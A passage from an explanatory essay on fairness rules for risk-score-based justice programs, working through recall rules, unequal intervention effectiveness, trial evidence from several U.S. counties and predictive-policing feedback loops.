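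Suppose the program still reaches 100 returners in total, but the help works for 30% of those it reaches in A and 50% of those it reaches in B.

| | Returns prevented, A / B | Prevalence, A / B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | | 6% / 4% | 1.50 | 2.00 points |
| Equal recall | 18 / 20 | 5.82% / 3.80% | 1.53 | 2.02 points |
| Prevalence-relative | 21 / 15 | 5.79% / 3.85% | 1.51 | 1.95 points |

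Equal recall widens both the ratio and the difference between the groups' recidivism rates. The prevalence-relative rule widens the ratio slightly but narrows the difference, because e_A ÷ e_B is 0.6, which is below the rule's limit for the ratio (0.67) and above its limit for the difference (0.44).

The limits also move as prevalence changes. As the ratio falls, the prevalence-relative rule gives group A less of an advantage, so the rule can offset less of a shortfall in effectiveness. With no newcomers, the ratio under this rule approaches e_B ÷ e_A instead of 1. If help works 80% as well in A as in B, the ratio falls from 1.5 towards 1.25. In the table's example, it rises slowly towards 1.67. Under equal recall, it would rise without limit, reaching 1.85 after ten periods, compared with less than 1.55 under the prevalence-relative rule.

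An agency could need years to find out which side of a limit it is on. Suppose 60% of the people it selects would return without help. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an effectiveness of 0.3 and one of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, it would need a randomized trial of about 2,000 people, half of whom would get no help. A program with 150 places would take about seven periods to serve the other half.

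### High risk and high benefit

The intervention's effectiveness might differ between groups because a risk model ranks people by their chance of returning without help, not by how much help would lower that chance. The two rankings can be very different.

For example, suppose help halves everyone's odds of returning (the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning). A 90% risk then falls to 82%, a 50% risk to 33% and a 10% risk to 5%. The person in the middle benefits most, though halving everyone's odds could also be called a kind of equal effectiveness. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) found a similar pattern in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, a study of reminders to renew student aid. Reminding the students least likely to apply worked worse than reminding students chosen at random.

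The relationship between risk and benefit can also differ between groups, so an agency can't assume that the same score means the same benefit for everyone. Liu, Raji and colleagues (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025) studied Cook County, Illinois, which for a time used risk scores to recommend supervised release before trial. Supervised release there means electronic monitoring. They estimated that it did slightly more to prevent missed court dates among higher-risk people. But at similar levels of risk, it did more for non-Hispanic white people than for Black people or white Hispanic people. They didn't think these estimates were enough to settle policy, and monitoring is very different from a service plan.

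Ranking by risk is good enough if the help works so well for nearly everyone that the remaining differences hardly matter. Liu, Raji and colleagues suggest that large cash payments to people at risk of losing their homes might meet this condition. A plan meant to change the course of someone's addiction seems less likely to meet it.

### Recall among people who would respond

If help would work for only some returners, an agency may care more about reaching those people than about reaching returners in general. In *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) define a responder as someone who would have a good outcome with help and a bad one without it, which here means a returner whom help would keep out of the justice system. They propose comparing groups by the share of their responders that the program selects.

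This responder recall is related to ordinary recall by a simple formula:

responder recall = recall × effectiveness among selected returners ÷ effectiveness among all returners in the group

Suppose recall is 10% in both groups and the help would work for half of all returners in each group. In B, it works equally well at every level of risk, so responder recall is also 10%. In A, it works for only a fifth of the selected returners, so responder recall is 4%. A responder in B is then two and a half times as likely to get help as one in A, although the program satisfies equal recall.

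Nobody can calculate responder recall directly, because nobody sees the same person both with and without help. A randomized trial doesn't solve this. If 70% of people in a trial return without help and 50% return with it, it could be that 20% are responders and the help harms nobody. But the results would be the same if 50% were responders and the help caused another 30% to return who would otherwise have stayed out.

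Kallus and Zhou prove that if help never harms anyone, a trial is enough:

responder recall = returns prevented among selected people ÷ returns the program would prevent if it helped the whole group

The trial must include people the program wouldn't normally select, because the denominator includes everyone. The assumption that the program harms no one is plausible for many services, but no data can confirm it. It is less plausible for a plea agreement with conditions, which gives a person new ways to get into trouble.

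An agency can instead assume a maximum share of people whom the help might harm and calculate a range for responder recall. Suppose helping the 100 selected people in group A prevents 20 returns, and helping the other 9,900 would prevent a net 198. If nobody is harmed, responder recall is 20 ÷ 218, or 9.2%. If the help could harm up to 1% of people, recall could be anywhere from 6.3% to 9.6%. The range is wide because even a few harmed people matter when the average benefit is small.

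Kallus and Zhou faced this difficulty with data from a French job-training experiment, where training raised employment by only 2.3 percentage points on average. Their ranges were wide, but the results suggested that choosing people by predicted benefit would select older responders at a rate up to 10 percentage points lower than younger ones.

### When success hides the returners

Even ordinary recall is hard to measure once a program prevents returns, because people who would have returned without it no longer appear in the records as returners. If the program works better for one group than another, these missing cases can lead an agency to move program places to the wrong group.

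If true recall is 10% in both groups in the example with effectiveness of 30% in A and 50% in B, the program reaches 60 people in A who would otherwise return, and 42 of them still do. In B it reaches 40, and 20 still return. The records therefore contain 582 returners in A and 380 in B. An agency that calculates recall from these records gets 7.2% in A and 5.3% in B. It would conclude that the program was reaching too few people in group B and move places there, which would widen the gap further.

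The distortion can arise even if the help works equally well in both groups. In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova imagine a school district that assigns tutors. Without a tutor, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail. The district already gives tutors to 60% of the minority students who need one and 40% of the majority students who do. It then adopts a model that, in each group, flags 80% of the students who failed and 10% of those who passed. Recall looks equal, but the model misses most of the students who passed only because they had a tutor.

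More of these students are in the minority group. If tutoring always works, the settings imply that the model flags 38% of the minority students who need a tutor and 52% of the majority students who do. A district that gave tutors only to flagged students would reach fewer minority students in need than before.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, recommend estimating what would have happened to everyone without help. Their method combines a model of who gets help with a model of how people fare without it, and it can still work if one model is wrong, as long as the other is right. It requires records of everything that affected both the decision to help and the outcome, and everyone must have had some chance of not being helped. A program that always serves the 150 people with the highest scores fails the second condition.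 If the program instead chose by lottery from a larger group of high scorers, some similar people would go without help and could serve as a comparison.

The Los Angeles design avoids the problem for a person's first return, because staff don't use a plan until then. Rodolfa and colleagues contrast this with job training, where nobody can tell which trainees would have found work anyway. Los Angeles has the same difficulty after the first return. If a man gets a plan in April and has no case the following year, the office can't tell whether the plan worked. To test the plans, it could use them for a random half of the people on the list who return and compare the two halves.

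### Moving places, changing the help, or selecting by benefit

If an agency finds that the help works less well in group A, it could respond in several ways. The next table applies each response to the same example. In every case, precision is 50% in both groups and the program reaches 100 returners.

| | Returners reached, A / B | Returns prevented, A / B | Total prevented | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
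| Equal recall | 60 / 40 | 18.0 / 20.0 | 38 | 1.53 |
| Prevalence-relative | 69 / 31 | 20.8 / 15.4 | 36 | 1.51 |
| Prevalence-relative, with extra places for A | 79 / 21 | 23.7 / 10.5 | 34 | 1.48 |
| Prevalence-relative, with better help in A | 69 / 31 | 34.6 / 15.4 | 50 | 1.47 |
| Selection by benefit alone | 0 / 100 | 0 / 50.0 | 50 | 1.71 |

To make up for the weaker help in A, the agency could multiply the ratio of A's recall to B's by e_B ÷ e_A. Recall in A would then be 2.5 times recall in B, instead of 1.5 times. This narrows the gap but shifts places to A, where each place prevents fewer returns. About four more people return per period than under equal recall, and some people in B who would return without help lose their places to people in A whom the help is less likely to benefit.

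Bachmat and Livni Navon adapt a compromise called proportional fairness, which in its original form maximizes the product of everyone's benefits. They prove that their version limits how much total benefit a program can lose. If the agency in the example maximized the product of the returns prevented in the two groups, it would give each group 100 places no matter how well the help worked. This would prevent 40 returns, more than either recall rule would, but the ratio would rise to 1.56.

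Whether group A should get extra places may depend on why the help works less well for its members. Kallus and Zhou give two reasons why job training might help one group less. Employers might discriminate against its members, or more of them might want jobs for which a lack of skills is a bigger obstacle than finding vacancies. They consider the disparity troubling if discrimination causes it, but perhaps not if the kinds of jobs people want do. We can't tell which explanation is right from the average effect for each group.

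Agencies can address the shortfall directly by improving the help. Rodolfa and colleagues urged them to use what they learn about unequal effects both to design interventions and to choose who gets them. In the example, raising effectiveness in A from 0.3 to 0.5 would prevent as many returns per dollar as before even if each place in A cost two-thirds more. But with a fixed budget, better help for A could mean fewer places overall, and some returners would get no help.

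Sometimes the agency may be offering the wrong service. Mashiat and colleagues used estimates for 3,375 homeless households to compare three kinds of help. Transitional housing, which comes with intensive support, was the best option for 68% of households, short-term help with renting for 27%, and an emergency shelter for 5%. Compared with the worst service, the best one raised the chance of staying out of the homeless system by an average of 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 for those with children. If an agency made these gains equal, households without children would end up further below what the best service could do for them, but if it made the shortfalls equal, households without children would gain more than families.

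Selecting people by estimated benefit would prevent the most returns if the estimates were accurate. In the example, group B would get every place, the program would prevent 50 returns instead of 38, and the ratio would rise to 1.71. If the program worked better in A, selecting by benefit would give A every place and narrow the gap faster than either recall rule. Requiring equal responder recall would give both groups some places, but it wouldn't keep the ratio from rising. When effectiveness is the same at every level of risk within a group, this rule selects the same people as equal recall, and the ratio rises to 1.53 because a smaller share of A's returners are responders.

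Benefit is also harder to estimate than risk. An agency can learn risk from old records, but it usually needs a trial to learn benefit, and estimates for individuals are noisy. Athey and colleagues did better with a hybrid method. They predicted each student's chance of applying without a reminder, then assumed that the reminder changed everyone's odds by the same factor. An agency could do the same with the chance of returning, but it would need to estimate a separate factor for each group to capture any difference in the intervention's effect between them.

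There is a moral case for continuing to select people by risk even when benefit can be measured. Liu, Raji and colleagues note that selecting by risk gives priority to the people who are worst off, which fits many people's idea of who deserves help. They want agencies to defend that choice openly on moral grounds rather than assume it is also the most efficient.

An agency could also divide the places between groups by one of the recall rules and then choose people within each group by estimated benefit. This would prevent more returns without taking places from either group. In both groups, high-risk people who are hard to help would be the most likely to lose out. Ghani also warned Congress that a system designed only for efficiency could leave behind people who are "more difficult or costly to help".

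## What have trials found about who benefits?

An agency that wants to know whether help works equally well in two groups has to compare people who were offered help with similar people who weren't. Researchers have done this in at least four American justice programs. In two, they chose at random who would be offered help, and in the other two they relied on events outside the defendants' control, such as which prosecutor was on duty. For the recall rules, it matters whether the benefit differs by risk, because a small program serves only the top of its ranking, and whether it differs by race, because the rules divide places between racial groups.

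### Mental health outreach in Johnson County

The Johnson County trial is the closest of the four to the Los Angeles program, because the county used a similar model to rank people by their risk of returning to jail. Rodolfa and colleagues selected people for the trial from May 2019 to January 2020, followed each for a year, and posted a draft of the results in September 2025. The county's mobile crisis team provided modest help, phoning people and then knocking on their doors to offer mental health care.

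The researchers suspected that people at the very top of the ranking might need more than the team could give, and that people at moderate risk might respond better. They therefore tested outreach at three levels of risk. When someone first appeared in the target population of about 8,000 people, the researchers assigned them at random, once and for all, to an outreach group or a control group. Each month they picked 100 people from the outreach group for the team to contact:

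- 40 from the high tier, drawn at random from the 50 people with the highest scores
- 40 from the middle tier, drawn at random from the middle fifth of the ranking
- 20 from the low tier, drawn at random from the bottom two-fifths

They drew a matching list from the control group, whose members could still use the county's ordinary services. The crisis team didn't know which tier anyone came from.

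The estimates are "intent-to-treat", meaning that they compare everyone on the two lists, including people whom the team never managed to reach. An agency should measure effectiveness in the same way when it compares recall rules, because recall counts everyone the program selects. The results for the high tier were:

| Within one year | Control group | Effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
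| Used a mental health center service | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Entered one of the center's programs | 10% | +4.5 points | 0.10 |
| Had an ambulance call | 17% | −2.9 points | 0.37 |
| Had an arrest | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Had a new jail booking | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | 0.08 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if outreach did nothing. Only the rise in service use is clearly more than chance. The three justice outcomes all moved in the right direction, which is encouraging, but they shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence, because an arrest often leads to a booking and a booking to days in jail.

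Bookings matter most for the recall rules because this county counts people as returners when they are booked again. A fall of 3.7 points from 51% means outreach prevented about 7% of returns. The 95% confidence interval ranges from about a quarter fewer returns to a tenth more. Even a reduction of a quarter is only half the 50% effectiveness in the two-group example, so a real program might narrow gaps much more slowly than in the example.

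The increase in service use also suggests that the effect on bookings was small. Outreach led about 11 more people per 100 to use the mental health center. If half of those 11 would otherwise have gone back to jail, and the center kept all of them out, outreach would have prevented five or six bookings per 100 people. The limit could be higher because the crisis team also referred people to other providers, and the county's data don't capture those referrals well.

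In the trial, 51% of the high-tier control group returned to jail, so the model's precision was also lower than the 82% it reached on past records. The trial drew on a narrower population, and the researchers excluded people for a year after they had appeared on two monthly lists, so later lists had to include lower-ranked people. The pandemic also reduced the number of bookings.

### Were the people at highest risk helped most?

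Rodolfa and colleagues conclude that outreach was most effective in the high-risk tier. Service use rose in all three tiers, but most in that one. In the other two, the effects on arrests, bookings and jail days were small and inconsistent in direction. This is evidence against the researchers' worry that the team would be unable to help the people at highest risk.

We should expect smaller effects in the lower tiers even if the help works equally well for all returners. If outreach prevents 7% of returns at every level of risk, it will lower a 51% return rate by 3.7 points but a 15% return rate by only 1 point. This trial was too small to distinguish a 1-point effect from zero. The ambulance results are a partial exception, because calls fell by about 3 points in both the high and middle tiers.

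The pandemic makes all of these results harder to interpret because it overlapped with everyone's year of follow-up. Monthly jail bookings in the county fell by about 40% from their usual 1,100, and the crisis team sent letters instead of knocking on doors. Among high-tier people who joined the trial before October 2019, who had at least six months of follow-up before the pandemic, outreach lowered bookings by 5.4 points and arrests by 7.3. Among those who joined later, it lowered them by 1.7 and 3.7 points. The researchers suggest that police and courts may have stopped jailing people for the minor offenses that outreach is best at preventing. That is plausible, but none of these four estimates was statistically significant, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

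The draft also gives two different sizes for the trial. The text reports 3,221 people, including 1,009 in the high tier, while the sample-size table adds up to 1,523, including 508 in the high tier. The smaller figures are almost certainly right. Nine monthly lists, each with 100 people for outreach and 100 for comparison, could include at most 1,800 people, and the margin of error on bookings is about what you would expect from 508 people.

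With 508 people, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect on bookings only if outreach lowered them by about 13 points, or a quarter of all returns. For the same chance of detecting a 3.7-point fall, it would have needed almost 6,000 people in the high tier.

Rodolfa and colleagues don't report effects by race. They didn't include race when checking that the outreach and control groups were similar, and the draft still contains a note to add the team's equity and ethics goals. This is a serious gap in a county where the unadjusted model reached white returners at a higher rate than non-white ones. But estimates by race would have been too imprecise to be very useful. If a quarter of the high tier were Black, for example, the trial could have reliably detected a difference between Black people and everyone else only if outreach lowered bookings by nearly 30 points more in one group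 than in the other.

### Jobs and therapy in Chicago

READI Chicago offered far more intensive help to men at extreme risk of shooting someone or being shot. It combined an 18-month subsidized job with group cognitive behavioral therapy, in which the men practiced noticing and questioning the thoughts that lead to violence. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which 2,456 men each had an even chance of being offered a place. An algorithm picked some of the men from police records, local outreach workers recommended others, and the rest were leaving jail or prison or were on parole.

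Over 20 months, the offer had no significant effect on the main outcome, an average of three measures of serious violence (p = 0.26). Men who took part had an estimated 65% fewer arrests for shootings and homicides, but this result was not significant once the researchers adjusted for testing multiple outcomes (p = 0.13).

The effect on serious violence differed by route (p = 0.03). Among participants whom outreach workers had recommended, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and men were victims of these crimes 43% less often. There were no significant effects among men who came by the other two routes. Serious violence fell substantially only among men with above-average predicted risk, but this pattern could have been chance (p = 0.33).

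Bhatt and colleagues found that the benefit came from a fairly small group of men whom outreach workers had recommended and the algorithm had also rated as high risk. Men with similar scores whom only the algorithm had identified showed no comparable improvement. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and they had not expected the trial to be large enough to detect moderate differences between groups. If the pattern is real, though, a program may help one person much more than another with the same risk score, depending on things that aren't in the records.

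Among men offered the program, 78% of those referred by outreach workers started it, compared with 37% of those referred by the algorithm, largely because staff couldn't find many of the men on the algorithm's list. Take-up can't fully explain the difference in results, since it was about the same for outreach referrals at every level of risk, but only those at higher risk seemed to benefit.

In other programs, unequal take-up could still make a service less effective for one group than for another. Suppose a service works equally well for everyone who uses it, but 78% of selected people in group B use it and only 37% in group A. Its effectiveness among selected people in A is then 47% of its effectiveness among those in B, well below the 67% needed for the prevalence-relative rule to narrow the recidivism ratio in the two-group example. An agency can check take-up by group within months,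 without a control group, and could improve it by keeping better address records or hiring outreach workers whom people already know.

READI can't show whether effects differ by race, because 97% of the men were Black. The researchers found no difference by age, but violence fell at two sites and not at the third.

The trial also shows that a valuable program may have little effect on recidivism as most agencies count it. Almost two-thirds of the control group were arrested for something within 20 months, and READI had few significant effects on arrests for anything other than shootings and homicides. Bhatt and colleagues still estimate that it saved society at least $182,000 per participant, because shootings are so costly, and most of that value would not show up in the share of men with any new arrest.

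### Avoiding a criminal record

In the other two studies, the help was mainly leniency. *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2021) studied people charged with nonviolent misdemeanors in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. An assistant district attorney decides at the first hearing whether to prosecute. Some attorneys are more lenient than others, and the office assigns them to courtrooms by availability, so whether a defendant gets a lenient one is close to random.

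This let the researchers estimate the effect of dropping cases that a lenient prosecutor would drop and a strict one would not, which made up about 10% of the 67,060 cases in their data. Dropping these cases lowered the defendant's chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by 29 percentage points, from 55%. The main analysis left out two-thirds of otherwise suitable cases because the prosecutor's name was missing. The results were similar when the researchers inferred many of the missing names from the prosecutors recorded for other cases in the same court on the same day or in the same week.

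The estimates varied widely with the defendant's history:

| Defendant's history | New complaint if prosecuted | Effect of dropping the case | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier complaint in the county | 26% | −18 points | 10 points |
| Earlier complaint in the county | 61% | −4 points | 23 points |
| No state criminal record | 32% | −26 points | 10 points |
| State record without a conviction | 37% | +55 points | 58 points |
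| State record with a conviction | 77% | +15 points | 47 points |

Agan and colleagues think leniency works mainly by sparing people a first criminal record, since a record can make it harder to find work. Someone who already has one would have less to gain. The estimates fit this explanation, but those for repeat defendants are too imprecise to rule out an equally large benefit. The difference between defendants with and without an earlier complaint is 14 points, with a standard error of about 25.

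*Diversion in the Criminal Justice System* (Mueller-Smith and Schnepel, 2020) studied people facing their first felony charge in Harris County, Texas. Defendants given diversion there usually pleaded guilty and completed a period of supervision, after which the judge dismissed the case and they avoided a felony conviction. A new penal code in 1994 suddenly cut the share of defendants who got diversion by 24 percentage points. In 2007, voters unexpectedly rejected a ballot measure to expand the jail, and the share rose by 18 points. The researchers compared defendants from before and after each change.

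Both comparisons produced similar results. Diversion lowered the chance of a new conviction over the next 10 years by 26 to 30 percentage points, or roughly half, and cut the number of new convictions by about three-quarters. When the researchers repeated the analysis on people who already had a felony record, they found no such benefit.

These results are discouraging for a program like the one planned in Los Angeles, where the model ranked only people with more than one earlier case or booking. Most of these people presumably already had a record. If leniency works by preventing a first record, diverting their cases may do little by itself, and any reduction in recidivism would have to come from the social services in their plans.

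The results also suggest that risk scores don't consistently identify who benefits most. In Suffolk County, the clear benefits were among first-time defendants, who were less than half as likely as repeat defendants to face a new complaint. A program that ranked everyone by risk would have put them near the bottom. Among first-time felony defendants in Harris County, by contrast, those at the highest risk benefited most.

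Of these four studies, only the one in Harris County provides direct evidence on race. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel found the largest effects among young Black men with a misdemeanor record, who were also the most likely to reoffend. They suggest that police may watch these men more closely, or that employers may hold a felony conviction against them more than against others.

The researchers based their main comparison on a risk score that combined age, sex, race or ethnicity, and earlier misdemeanor convictions. They preferred this to comparing racial groups because Black defendants were on average about two years younger than white defendants, so a difference by race could partly reflect age. They report that a conventional subgroup comparison showed the same pattern. We can reasonably conclude that diversion helped young Black men a great deal, but it is harder to say how much of the extra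 benefit was related to race.

It is also unclear whether diversion cut high-risk defendants' convictions by a larger percentage than other defendants', which it must do to lower the recidivism ratio. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel report that diversion halved the gap in new convictions between defendants at the 90th percentile of risk and those in the middle. But halving everyone's convictions would also halve that gap and leave the ratio unchanged. The employment results are stronger evidence that high-risk defendants benefited more, because diversion effectively closed the employment gap between the same two groups.

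Agan and colleagues expect Black residents of Suffolk County to benefit disproportionately if prosecutors drop more nonviolent misdemeanor cases, because about 46% of defendants in such cases are Black, compared with 24% of the county's residents. Their argument depends on how many people in each group the policy reaches, so it could be true even if dropping a case helped the average Black defendant somewhat less than the average white one.

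### Can anyone pick the people who will benefit?

If benefit varies this much, an agency might prefer to select the people likely to benefit most. The READI trial suggests that experienced staff find this difficult. The program asked outreach workers to recommend the men at highest risk, but the workers said in interviews that they also considered whether a man was ready to change. They were good at finding men who would join, but three-quarters of the men they recommended had below-average risk scores or no score, and those men showed no measurable benefit. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that outreach workers and an algorithm may choose better together than either does alone.

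Staff may not use statistical estimates of benefit. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which unemployment caseworkers were chosen at random to receive a tool that recommended the job program with the greatest estimated effect for each client. The caseworkers largely ignored it. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether the recommendations were any good, but it shows that an agency needs its staff's cooperation as well as a good estimate.

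A risk score is simpler to produce, but it doesn't guarantee better outcomes either. Liu and colleagues contrast two education programs. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomized trial found that advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. In Wisconsin, a study without random assignment found that a statewide system that warned schools which students might drop out had weak effects or none. One possible reason is that the Georgia program had advisers who acted on the data, while schools in Wisconsin had to find help for the students themselves.

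Selecting people by how much they benefit also puts efficiency in conflict with equal treatment again. Chicago Booth describes a mathematical model of a service in which one of two groups responds better to intensive help. Giving both groups the same chance of that help made the system more than 15% less efficient in some scenarios, though that figure depends on the model's hypothetical groups.

### How often is help equally effective?

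These studies do not establish whether programs prevent the same share of returns in different racial groups. Only the Harris County study offers direct evidence of a difference.

In Harris County, diversion seems to have worked at least as well for young Black men as for other first-time defendants. This is mildly reassuring for the prevalence-relative rule, which depends on help being nearly as effective in the group with higher prevalence. But diversion there changed defendants' legal status in court, before anyone had to find them or persuade them to turn up. Programs that depend on phone calls, trust and regular attendance can fail one group in more ways, as the difference in take-up between READI's referral routes suggests.

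Trials haven't found a consistent relationship between risk and benefit either. In Johnson County, Chicago and Harris County, the largest estimated effects were among people at higher risk, while in Suffolk County they were among people at lower risk. The student-aid reminders that Athey and colleagues studied also worked poorly for the students least likely to apply. An agency therefore can't infer from another program's results how well its own help works for the people it ranks as highest risk.

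Most of the comparisons were also too imprecise for a finding of no difference to support the claim that help works equally well across groups. For example, READI's p-value of 0.33 for differences by predicted risk is compatible with both equal and very unequal effects. To argue that help works equally well in two groups, an agency needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude differences that would change which rule it prefers.

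### How large a trial would be needed?

The two-group example gives a natural standard for a difference that matters. The prevalence-relative rule stops narrowing the recidivism ratio when help works two-thirds as well in group A as in group B. Suppose an agency wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Half the people in the trial are in each group, half of each group gets an offer, and half of the people without an offer return, about the same as in Johnson County's high tier. The approximate number of people needed is

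N = 31 ÷ D²

where D is the difference between the two groups' effects on the return rate. If help lowers the rate by 25 points in B and 17 in A, D is about 0.083. The formula gives about 4,500 people, and a more exact calculation about 4,100. The table uses the exact version and assumes that the program can serve 1,200 new people a year, the most that Johnson County's crisis team could contact.

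| Returns prevented, B / A | Fall in return rate, B / A | People in the trial | Years to serve half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 33% | 25 / 17 points | 4,100 | 2 |
| 25% / 17% | 12.5 / 8.3 points | 18,000 | 7 |
| 10% / 7% | 5 / 3.3 points | 112,000 | 47 |

The weaker the help, the larger the trial has to be, because a third of a small effect is hard to detect. The estimate for bookings in Johnson County is closest to the last row, where a trial would need 14 times as many people as the county's whole target population. Even a trial of the size in the first row would need more people than the READI trial had. If group A makes up a fifth of the trial instead of half, every figure in the table rises by more than 50%.

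Old court records can cover far more people than a trial, but more cases don't always make an estimate more precise. Suffolk County had more than 33,000 cases involving repeat defendants, but the standard error for that group was 23 points because the choice of prosecutor changed what happened in so few of those cases.

Agencies could learn more by running the same trial in many places and combining the results, provided they offer similar help and record race in the same way. They could also measure days in jail, which is more informative than whether a person returned at all. Going by the margins of error in Johnson County, a trial would need about 1,300 people in the high tier to detect the estimated fall in jail days, compared with almost 6,000 for bookings. But jail days can fall because stays get shorter, even if just as many people return, so an agency couldn't use a difference in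 jail days between groups to determine how its program affected the recidivism gap.

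## Do the results hold when the program is run by police?

When police run the program, recall in proportion to prevalence can widen the gap it was meant to close. This can happen because police help create the records that an agency uses to measure prevalence, and because being selected may add to a person's record instead of preventing new entries.

### What the records count

Recorded cases and bookings are a poor measure of crime, partly because they depend on where officers patrol and who calls them. Two people can commit the same offense, and only one may end up with a record. Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, argues that researchers often treat arrest data as fixed traits of individuals when the data describe how police deal with different groups. Rodolfa and colleagues warn that these records can distort comparisons between groups, since police may enforce the law more heavily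 in some communities than in others.

Suppose groups A and B behave identically, with 1,000 offenders among the 10,000 people in each. Police patrol A more heavily, so they record 60% of its offenders and only 40% of B's. The recorded prevalences are then 6% and 4%, as before, a ratio of 1.5. If precision is the same in both groups, equal recall carries this bias over to the list, so a person in A is 1.5 times as likely to be selected as a person in B. The prevalence-relative rule squares the ratio, so a person in A is 2.25 times as likely to be selected.

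In a supportive program, setting recall in proportion to prevalence gives more help to the group that police watch most closely. Rodolfa and colleagues saw this as an advantage, describing it as a way to counteract differences in recorded rates that might come from biased data. If heavy policing sends more people in A to jail, more people in A have a jail stay that help could prevent, whether or not they behave any worse than people in B. But the approach is only a partial remedy, because helping individuals doesn't change where officers patrol. It also gives less help to any group whose problems police rarely hear about.

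In a punitive program, the same rule sends more enforcement to the group that police already watch too closely. Rodolfa and colleagues recognized that their model could be misused if given to "the wrong agency", and say they worked with the organizations involved to prevent this.

### Reversing the sign

In the supportive model, each period's help reduced prevalence from p to p × (1 − e × r), where e is effectiveness and r is recall. Now suppose that officers follow and stop the people on the list, and so record offenses by some people who would otherwise have had no new record. The sign changes:

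next recorded prevalence = p × (1 + d × r)

Here d is the number of people surveillance adds to the recorded returners for each returner on the list. At 50% precision, the list has one non-returner for each returner, so if surveillance gives half of those non-returners a new record, d is 0.5. The table assumes that officers keep watching these people and recording their offenses in later rounds, that nobody's behavior changes, and that the list always includes 100 returners.

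| | Recorded prevalence, A / B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6% / 4% | 1.50 | 2.0 points |
| Equal recall, after 1 round | 6.30% / 4.20% | 1.50 | 2.1 points |
| Prevalence-relative, after 1 round | 6.35% / 4.15% | 1.53 | 2.2 points |
| Equal recall, after 10 rounds | 9.00% / 6.00% | 1.50 | 3.0 points |
| Prevalence-relative, after 10 rounds | 9.63% / 5.37% | 1.79 | 4.3 points |

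Equal recall keeps the recorded ratio at 1.5, but the difference grows because both rates rise. The prevalence-relative rule increases both the ratio and the difference every round. Each increase in the recorded gap raises A's recall target for the next list, so A's share of the newly recorded people climbs from 69% in the first round to 76% in the tenth. In a supportive program, the same rule favors A less over time because the gap closes.

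The rise stops if people leave the population. If newcomers with the original rates replace a fifth of each group per round, the recorded rates level off at 7.5% and 5% under equal recall. They level off at about 7.9% and 4.6%, a ratio of 1.69, under the prevalence-relative rule.

Equal recall is neutral only if d is the same in both groups. If precision is 40% in A and 50% in B, the list has 1.5 non-returners for every returner in A. This raises d in A to 0.75, and the recorded ratio grows to 1.54 after one round of equal recall. Officers who search people in A more readily could have the same effect even if the list were equally precise for both groups.

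### Studies of feedback and reporting

Most research on this kind of loop concerns places rather than people, but the mechanism is similar. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) imagine one officer and two neighborhoods. Each day the officer chooses a neighborhood at random, with probability proportional to the number of incidents recorded there so far. Any crime the officer finds adds to that neighborhood's count.

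If two neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run division of patrols depends on the starting counts and early luck, and no one can learn from the data that the neighborhoods are alike. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one neighborhood and an 11% chance in the other, the officer eventually patrols only the second. Sending patrols in proportion to recorded crime is the nearest equivalent of equal recall, so this example shows that even a slight difference in d between groups can lead to large errors.

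Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because people can call the police no matter where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports don't remove the problem, but their formula suggests that reports can shrink it a great deal. If reports count as much as the officer's discoveries, and both reflect true crime, the neighborhood with the 10% rate gets 46.4% of patrols, close to its 47.6% share of the crime.

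Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If officers spend 90% of their days in one of two neighborhoods, the system should discard 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In their simulations, patrols were then split roughly in proportion to the true crime rates. A police force with a list of people could try something similar by leaving out offenses that officers found only because a person was on the list. But Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if the recorded incidents don't reflect true crime.

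The results apparently didn't hold in Oakland, California. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared the city's 2010 drug arrests with estimates of where drug users lived. They made the estimates by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city.

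Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold software for predicting where crime would happen. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were similar. Lum and Isaac also ran a simulation that assumed officers sent to a targeted area would find 20% more crime there. The algorithm's predictions of crime became increasingly concentrated in the places it had already picked.

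One objection to the Oakland study is that people don't necessarily commit drug offenses at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group replies that roughly 65% of the incidents involved possession rather than selling, and that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimates of where users live. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, report a stronger objection from PredPol, which said it used neither drug offenses nor arrests to make its predictions. The Oakland study therefore shows what the algorithm would do with such data, but not what PredPol's customers were doing.

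The assumption that patrols find more crime doesn't always hold either. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Pittsburgh in which officers made 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots and only four arrests, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in the temporary hot spots and 24% in the long-standing ones. With so few arrests, d would have been close to zero. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which reports the trial, explains that the researchers chose to predict serious violence because whether it is recorded depends less on an officer being nearby.

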